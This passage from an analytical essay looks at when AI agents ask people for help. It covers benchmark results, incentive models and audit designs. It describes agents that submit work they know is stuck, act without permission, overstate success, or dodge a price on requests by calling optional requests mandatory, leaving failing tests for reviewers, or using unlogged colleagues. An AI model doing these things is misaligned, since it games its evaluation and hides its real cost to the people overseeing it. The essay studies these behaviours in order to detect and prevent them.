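| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software engineering | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

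More than half of the two GPT models' questions were relevant, but the models left most of the gaps unresolved. GPT-5.3-Codex would rank first in both kinds of task if precision were the only measure.

Completion rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. A database task has about four gaps. If an agent resolves each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it has a 14 per cent chance of resolving all four in one attempt and a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to the result for Opus 4.6. With a recall of 0.9, those chances rise to 66 and 96 per cent. Improving recall can therefore raise completion rates considerably in tasks with several gaps.

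Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, which matches the overconfident coding agent. By contrast, in 45 per cent of the cases classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Correcting that model's confidence would not be enough, because it noticed the problem and still didn't ask.

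A price is therefore not the only cause of under-asking, though the models may have learned something like a price in earlier training. Elfeki and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing because they supply complete instructions and score only the result. An agent trained on such tasks would have little reason to ask.

HiL-Bench probably makes agents look worse than they would in ordinary work, because Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that the models almost always failed without asking questions. The simulated person also rejects any question that isn't about a planted gap, even one that a real developer would find useful.

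### Commercial coding tools

Developers usually run these models inside a product that supplies its own instructions and tools. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such products, including Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, the agents rarely asked questions. Some products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code.

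The researchers then gave the agents detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with an extra tool for asking. Codex did best when told that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and its completion rate over three attempts rose from 7 to 53 per cent. With the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt, and its completion rate rose from 3 to 12 per cent. Its best rate with any instructions was 15 per cent.

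A different change helped Claude Code more. The original guidance let agents skip a question if they thought they could find the answer in the code. When Trinh and colleagues told Claude Code that an answer implied by the code was not enough, its completion rate rose by 22 per cent in relative terms. The same change did not help Codex, which was already asking questions at close to its highest rate.

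These results suggest that much of Codex's under-asking was default behavior that instructions could change. But every test task had gaps, so the results don't show how many needless questions the stronger instructions would cause on tasks without gaps. An agent forbidden to rely on implied answers will probably ask developers about things it could have worked out. Even with the best instructions, every product missed many gaps.

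### Newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench rose sharply during 2026. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 led Elfeki and colleagues' leaderboard with a completion rate of 27.7 per cent over three attempts. On 22 October, Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. If the leaderboard still uses the same measure, the best model now does almost as well as earlier models did with full information.

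The October ranking gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how many questions the models asked or how many were relevant. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so companies could have trained on them. Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, has led Meta's AI work since the summer of 2025, according to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*. But GPT-6 Astra, which comes from another company, also scored far above the June results.

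Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the new models as asking for clarification when needed and checking in before doing anything important. HiL-Bench tests only whether agents ask for clarification, not whether they check in when they have all the facts they need but lack permission to act.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how models handle permission in 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In each one, a model saw an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and could act, ask for approval, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and the table compares some of the models' choices with the majority label.

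| Model | Acts when the annotators would not | Does not act when they would |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

The labels are a rough guide. The three students who assigned them all agreed on only a little over half, and other users may want more or less independence from an agent than these students do.

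In a further test, the models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the models no longer saw the proposed action and could have chosen a milder one that needed no approval. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent will ask just because it says, when questioned, that it should.

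### Testing for under-asking

An ordinary log shows the questions an agent asked but not the ones it should have asked, so the designer needs tasks with known gaps to measure recall. One way to create such a task is to take one the agent can already do, remove a detail it can't guess or find elsewhere, and supply that detail only if the agent asks. The agent should fail without the detail and succeed with it. The designer should also test the complete version of each task, where any question about that detail is unnecessary.

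Agents need to be able to ask at any point in these tests. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it resolved 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could access the database. Most gaps become visible only once the work has begun, so a product that allows questions only during planning would block many of the useful ones. Asking late also has a drawback. Scale Labs removed information from tasks in three other benchmarks and found that asking recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. Scale Labs suggests that an early misunderstanding can cause further failures once the agent has started work.

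Good test tasks take a lot of work to make. Each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review. A designer with a smaller budget could start from finished projects in which a developer had to clarify something, since the question and its answer are already on record.

Elfeki and colleagues combine recall and precision into a single score, Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

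Ask-F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. An agent that resolves 80 per cent of five gaps with 50 questions has a precision of 8 per cent and a score of 14.5 per cent. But the formula gives recall and precision equal weight, whatever a person's time is worth. Suppose a task has four gaps, each worth 0.25, and a relevant question resolves one gap. Agent A has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5, so it gains 0.9 with 7.2 questions. Agent B has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.9, so it gains 0.5 with 2.2 questions. Both have an Ask-F1 of 64 per cent, but A is better at prices below about 0.08 per question and B is better at higher prices. The designer should therefore report recall, precision and the number of questions separately, and use λ to compare agents.

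Testing the agent at several prices helps find the cause of low recall. In this made-up test, guessing wrong on half of the gaps only makes the task fail, so their answers are worth 0.25. Guessing wrong on the other half also causes harm, so their answers are worth 0.75.

| Price | Gaps resolved by a well-designed agent | Reward omits the harm | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
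| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Real agents will change more gradually, but the pattern is still informative. If recall is low even at a price near zero, the cause is probably the agent's beliefs or habits, as with the models on HiL-Bench. If recall falls equally for harmless and harmful gaps as the price rises, the reward probably leaves out the harm. The sweep can't show that the price itself is too high. To check that, the designer has to compare λ with the time people spend or the choices they make. A sweep may also require retraining the agent at each price.

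Matched pairs give a more direct test of whether an agent takes harm into account. Most of Pochampally's scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. An agent should be more willing to act when it can undo the action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, but its behaviour didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that varied how bad a mistake would be. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models, although its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. An agent can therefore score well on average while ignoring the stakes. However, more than half of the pairs that varied the stakes or reversibility also changed something else, which weakens the test.

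### Exempting high-stakes requests

A designer who can't estimate a harm well enough to include it in the reward can remove the penalty for asking the person about certain actions. This helps if the penalty was keeping the agent from asking. An overconfident agent still wouldn't ask, because it sees no value in the answer, so the software also has to block the action until the person approves it. Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

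Mandatory confirmation is worthwhile if

(chance that the action is wrong) × (chance that the person notices) × harm > cost of confirming

If a mistake does harm worth 2 and a confirmation takes effort worth 0.1, a person who notices every mistake should confirm any kind of action that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. If they notice only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. When an agent is wrong once in a hundred times, the same confirmation is justified only if a mistake would do harm worth at least 10, or 20 if the person notices half of the mistakes. A rule that requires confirmation for too many routine actions therefore wastes effort, and people who have approved 99 correct actions may not read the hundredth request carefully.

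A specific list of actions that need approval will probably work better than an instruction to ask about anything important. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules that determined the right decision, their accuracy was 97.3 to 100 per cent. The remaining risk comes from actions that nobody thought to list.

### Charging only for avoidable questions

Another remedy is to charge only for avoidable questions, meaning those whose answer was in the files, had already been given by the person, or would not affect the result. The coding agent would then be charged for asking which programming language the shop uses, but not for asking about an undocumented discount rule. A price of 0.3 on all questions had kept the agent from asking about the discounts, but it would ask if the same price applied only to avoidable questions.

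However, unavoidable questions can also be trivial. Suppose nobody has written down the preferred colour of a button, the answer is worth 0.02, and the developer's effort is worth 0.05. At a price of zero, the agent asks, and each such question loses 0.03 overall. A reduced price would be safer than none. At λ = 0.03, the agent would skip the question about the button and still ask about the discounts.

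Someone also has to decide which questions were avoidable. In training tasks with planted gaps, the designer knows. In real work, a person or a language model has to judge whether the agent could reasonably have found the answer, and an answer in the files may still take a long search to find. A judge that is too strict will again penalize the agent for questions the designer wanted to protect.

Better questions can raise recall without adding to the person's work. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) compares a model trained to ask questions with the same model following a prompt, on 42 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Training raised the share of questions that led to a record needed for the task by 19 to 27 percentage points and the share of needed records found by 32 to 51 percentage points, while the number of questions fell slightly. The customers were simulated,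 so these gains still need testing with real people. Scale AI reports that training on HiL-Bench raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Guarantees against under-asking usually depend on the agent's estimates. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model estimates its chance of success from signs of its own uncertainty, and passes the task to a stronger model if doing so has a higher expected value. The paper proves a limit on how much this rule can lose, which depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. In simulations, the rule failed when the estimates were poor. The helper was another model, so the results don't show how the rule would affect people.

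A rule based on familiarity can avoid this weakness. The agent stores every situation in which a person has given it an answer. When a new situation comes up, it finds the most similar stored one. If the two differ by at most a threshold d, the agent reuses the stored answer. Otherwise it asks, however confident it is.

Suppose that reusing an answer loses at most L for each unit of difference between the situations. If the agent reuses answers only for differences of up to d, it loses at most L × d whenever it doesn't ask. If the designer sets d = λ/L, this loss is never greater than λ, the penalty for a request. The agent can't under-ask, provided that λ matches the real value of the person's time. For example, if L is 0.5 and λ is 0.05, the agent should reuse answers only for differences of up to 0.1.

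The total number of requests is also limited. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and the agent asks only when a new situation is more than 0.1 from every stored one. At most ten points can be that far apart, so the agent makes at most ten requests. Most of them come early, when the agent asks about everything unfamiliar, including questions whose answers turn out to be worth little.

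The limit rises quickly with more features. If five numbers describe each situation, and two situations count as different when any number differs by more than 0.1, the limit is 10^5, or 100,000 requests. People would not answer that many, so the rule is practical only if a few features determine the right action, or if the agent's work stays within a small range of situations.

The guarantee also requires correct answers, stable preferences and a measure of similarity that includes everything important. For example, if an agent compares actions by the file's name, size and folder but not by whether they can be undone, it could treat permission to move a file to the Trash as permission to delete it permanently.

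## Finding human effort that the price does not record

A price on requests can reduce their number without saving anyone much time. Suppose the coding agent used to send the developer three separate questions about the checkout. After training under a price, it puts two of them in one message, sends the third to a tester on another team, and leaves a failing refund test for whoever reviews the code. The developer's log now contains one request instead of three, but the developer, tester, and reviewer together may spend more time on the task than the developer did before.

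### Why effort moves to where it is free

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of this problem. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

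α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the employer's benefit from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort. It is the effort that leaves the unmeasured task when the worker puts one more unit into the measured one. (The full formula also lowers α if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

For an agent, the measured task could be avoiding requests and the unmeasured task could be avoiding repairs. In the checkout example, guessing instead of asking raised the probability of a repair from 0.05 to 0.3, and a repair took effort worth 0.5. Each avoided question added 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of repair effort. If answering takes effort worth 0.3 and the agent's objective does not count repairs, the best price for a question is 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175. The agent asks at that price because the answer is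 worth 0.25 to it. At a price of 0.3 it would guess, although asking is better for the whole system.

If each avoided question added repair effort worth 0.4, the formula would give a price of −0.1, and the designer should reward the agent for asking. The correction has the opposite sign if avoiding questions also reduces repairs. An agent that reads the files carefully, for example, may avoid both questions and errors, and the price should then be higher than the effort of answering. A designer therefore needs to know whether repairs rise or fall as questions become rarer. A single corrected price will still be wrong for some tasks, since a lower price also encourages trivial questions that prevent no repairs.

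Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when it is best to offer no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, and taking care slows the builder down, a bonus for speed does more harm than good, and the homeowner should pay a fixed sum. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers. A trained agent may not do the same for work that its reward leaves out, so a designer can't count on removing the price to solve the problem.

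Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let g, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the score, and not the designer's real aim, drives the agent. Relative to the designer's own weight w, the agent's weight on each dimension is

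- g · (r ÷ w) + (1 − g) if the evaluation covers it with weight r
- 1 − g if the evaluation leaves it out

Suppose a designer cares equally about avoiding requests and avoiding repairs, but the score counts only requests, with r equal to w. If results grow with the square root of effort, the agent should split its effort equally between the two. At g = 0.5 it puts only 20 per cent into avoiding repairs, and at g = 0.8 only 4 per cent.

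Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow with the number of tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions to check, and 20 give 210. Giving a coding agent access to email, chat and an issue tracker could add ways of using people's time faster than the designer can add checks.

They also argue that one overall score can't solve the problem because it carries only one dimension of information. This goes too far, since the designer's aim in their model is itself a single weighted sum, and a score equal to that sum would give the agent the right incentives. A total of human minutes is also one number, and it can cover answers, repairs and colleagues' time if the measurement includes them all. The paper is purely theoretical.

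### Routes around the price

The table lists five ways in which an agent could use human effort without paying the full price for it.

| Route | Example | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions in one message | One message asks about coupons, refunds, taxes and shipping | The number of separate questions, and the minutes spent answering |
| A request phrased as a statement | "I will combine the discounts unless you object" | Replies to messages that did not count as requests, and time spent reading them |
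| An optional request labelled as mandatory | The agent claims that company rules require approval of a button's colour | The exempted messages, set against the written list of required requests |
| Unfinished work left for a reviewer | The agent submits code with a failing refund test | Edits and working time after the agent hands over the task |
| Help from people whose time is free to the agent | The agent asks a tester on another team | All messages from the agent's accounts, and the tester's own time log |

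Some of these routes can also save effort. One message with three related questions interrupts the developer once instead of three times. A stated assumption needs no reply if it is right, although the developer still has to read and consider it. To tell whether effort was saved or only moved, the designer needs the total human minutes for the task. The designer therefore has to put the same task number on messages, code changes and time logs, because otherwise a repair with its own ticket looks like new work.

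### What the interruption-budget experiment found

The caps that Zhang and colleagues tested counted messages, which gave agents a reason to bundle questions. These are the averages per customer-service conversation:

| Limit on optional messages | Optional messages | Questions in them | Questions per message | Messages with several questions | Required messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 5.39 | 1.90 | 52.5% | 3.44 |
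| Three | 1.90 | 3.68 | 1.94 | 55.2% | 3.66 |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.85 | 1.97 | 57.7% | 3.65 |
| One | 0.84 | 1.74 | 2.07 | 64.1% | 3.70 |

Agents bundled questions more often as the limit tightened, but this undid little of the saving. A limit of one reduced messages by 70 per cent and separate questions by 68 per cent. The small increase in bundling may not be a response to the limit, because agents may ask for several details at the start of a conversation anyway, and a limit of one leaves little besides that opening message.

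Required messages rose by about 0.26 under a limit of one, while optional messages fell by 2. If the whole rise came from optional requests sent as required messages, it would offset 13 per cent of the saving. That explanation is unlikely, because the number of required messages hardly varied between limits of one, two and three. It was also 3.67 under the value-of-information rule, which had no limit and did not reduce optional messages.

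A price on optional requests can miss much of a user's work even if the agent does nothing to avoid the price. In telecom support with no limit, GPT-6-Astra sent 1.6 optional messages and about 11.7 exempt ones per conversation. The exemption covers documented troubleshooting, in which users carry out steps on their own phones.

The classifier that decides which messages count has written rules that block some ways around the cap. An instruction to the user counts as a request even without a question mark, and a message that mixes required and optional requests counts as optional. The classifier's 91 per cent agreement with human annotators comes from a sample whose mix of messages the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary traffic. The figure also doesn't separate requests that escaped the cap from those that the classifier wrongly counted.

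The classifier's accuracy could fall once an agent trains against it. Suppose one wording in ten gets past the classifier. An untrained agent uses that wording by chance, but training rewards that wording every time, so the agent may come to use it routinely. A designer should therefore repeat the human check on messages from the trained agent. Zhang and colleagues told their agents about the cap but did not train them under it, so their results can't show how large this effect is.

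### Substitution and concealment

An agent that sends fewer, longer messages because each message has a price is making an ordinary substitution. It conceals effort only if it acts to keep that effort out of the record, for example by calling a request mandatory when it has worked out that it isn't. The remedies differ because a better price can correct substitution, but concealment also makes the agent's reports unreliable.

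The same log entry can fit either explanation, so a designer needs an experiment to tell them apart. The designer could give the agent a free channel to a tester in every run, with instructions that say the designer reads the channel's log in half of the runs and that nobody reads it in the other half. If the agent used the channel equally in both, price would be enough to explain its behavior. If it used the channel mainly when it expected no reader, that would suggest concealment. The designer could also ask the agent afterwards whom it consulted and compare the answer with the log.

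None of the studies cited here tested for or found concealment under a charge on human requests. The evidence for substitution is also thin. Zhang and colleagues' results show at most a slight shift towards bundling. Sun and colleagues' agent asked real participants extra high-effort questions, but this may only reflect the simulated user's ratings.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would spend some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, but they give only part of an argument for this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that cheat on tests and coding agents that overstate their success in real sessions. These cases are a reason to run the experiment, but they don't involve a price on human time, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often an agent would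 hide requests.

### Measuring minutes from the person's side

People can log, by task number, the time they spend on anything an agent sends or leaves behind. The log includes time spent on bundled questions, stated assumptions and supposedly mandatory confirmations, whatever the agent calls them. The logs can also supply the data for predicting, during training, how many minutes people will spend.

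Keeping the log takes effort. A developer who handles 20 items a day and spends 15 seconds recording each one loses five minutes a day. Automatic timers reduce this loss, but they expose more of the developer's working habits to an employer and may count a coffee break as work on the agent's question.

An agent can still use the time of customers and colleagues who keep no log without being charged for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can restrict competing activities when it can't measure and reward the main one well. For an agent, this could mean software that lets it contact people only through one logged channel, with a price on everyone's time. The restriction may keep the agent from reaching the one colleague who has the answer, and the log can still miss repairs that people make months later.

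### Charging by content

An agent charged per message has too much incentive to bundle its questions, while one charged per question has no incentive to bundle them at all. Suppose a person needs one minute to recover from each interruption and half a minute to answer each question. Three questions then take 4.5 minutes of the person's time if sent separately and 2.5 minutes if sent in one message.

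| Charge | Three messages | One message with three questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per message | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 per question | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 per message and 0.5 per question | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Only the last charge rewards bundling by exactly the time it saves. If some questions take much longer than others, the designer can replace the 0.5 with a prediction for each question.

The charge can also depend on whether the person is likely to have the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that, on software tasks, success levelled off as agents asked more questions, while the share of questions that users could answer fell. The paper therefore rewards agents for seeking important information that the user can supply, rather than for how many questions they ask. Differences in message content can also change a result considerably. For Grok-4.6 in telecom support with a limit of one, Zhang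 and colleagues' memory-guided review reduced messages by 17.4 per cent but user-attention cost by only 8.1 per cent.

Charging by content requires a judge to score every message, and people to check the judge. An agent may also learn to phrase its messages so that the judge scores them as easy, without making the work any easier. The charge doesn't cover repairs, help outside the logged channel, or statements that the classifier fails to recognise as requests.

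### Auditing finished tasks

An auditor can find repairs by taking a random sample of finished tasks, tracing what people changed afterwards and asking them how long it took. The sample has to be fairly large. If 5 per cent of tasks lead to unrecorded repairs, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none, while a sample of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance. At half an hour per task, auditing 100 tasks takes 50 hours, which the designer should also count as human effort.

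Counting complaints would be easier but misleading. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people worked with language-model responses, some of which contained errors. People wrote follow-up requests in 54 per cent of trials when the model had asked no clarifying questions and in 40 per cent when it had, so the questions seem to have saved effort later. But after answering questions, people also noticed fewer of the errors (40 per cent instead of 50) and named fewer of them in their requests (30 per cent instead of 38). A log of these requests would make the model that asked questions look about a fifth less error-prone, although both groups saw the same number of erroneous responses. An auditor therefore has to look for errors independently, including in tasks that nobody complained about.

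The designer could charge the agent for the repairs that the audit finds. With one task in ten audited, each repair found would have to count ten times to make the average charge correct. A charge of 0.5 would then become 5, while success earns only 1, and such large, rare charges would make training erratic.

It may be better to use the audit to correct the price of requests. Suppose raising λ saves 200 minutes of answering over a set of tasks, but adds 120 minutes of repair, as estimated from samples taken before and after the change. Each minute saved on answering then adds 0.6 minutes of repair. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the price should be 40 per cent of the real cost of answering. This correction still leaves out errors that appear after the audit, and help from people the auditor doesn't think to ask.

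### Keeping reports of uncertainty free

A reviewer can work faster if the agent reports which parts it hasn't tested or doesn't trust. If such a report is charged as a request, the agent has a reason to leave it out. Charging for repairs can have the same effect. Suppose a fault takes 20 minutes to repair if the agent reports it, and 60 if the reviewer has to find it first. If reviewers find only 30 per cent of unreported faults, the expected charge for not reporting the fault is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, which is less than the 20 for reporting it.

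The designer can charge nothing for a report and reduce the charge for repairing a reported fault, in this case to 10 minutes. The agent then does better by reporting a fault than by staying silent, and better still by fixing it if the fix costs the agent less than that charge. An audit that found more of the unreported faults would allow a higher charge.

Free reports still take time to read, and an agent can use them to avoid the price. It could write "I am unsure whether refunds should include the discount" and get an answer without recording a request. It could also mark every part of its work as uncertain and leave all the checking to the reviewer. The designer can limit the exemption to a short report at handover, charge for any questions in it, and use the audit to compare the parts that the agent marked with those it didn't. If 40 per cent of the marked parts contain faults and only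 2 per cent of the others do, the reviewer can use the reports to decide where to look. If the two rates are about the same, the agent is shifting its checking to the reviewer without being charged for it.
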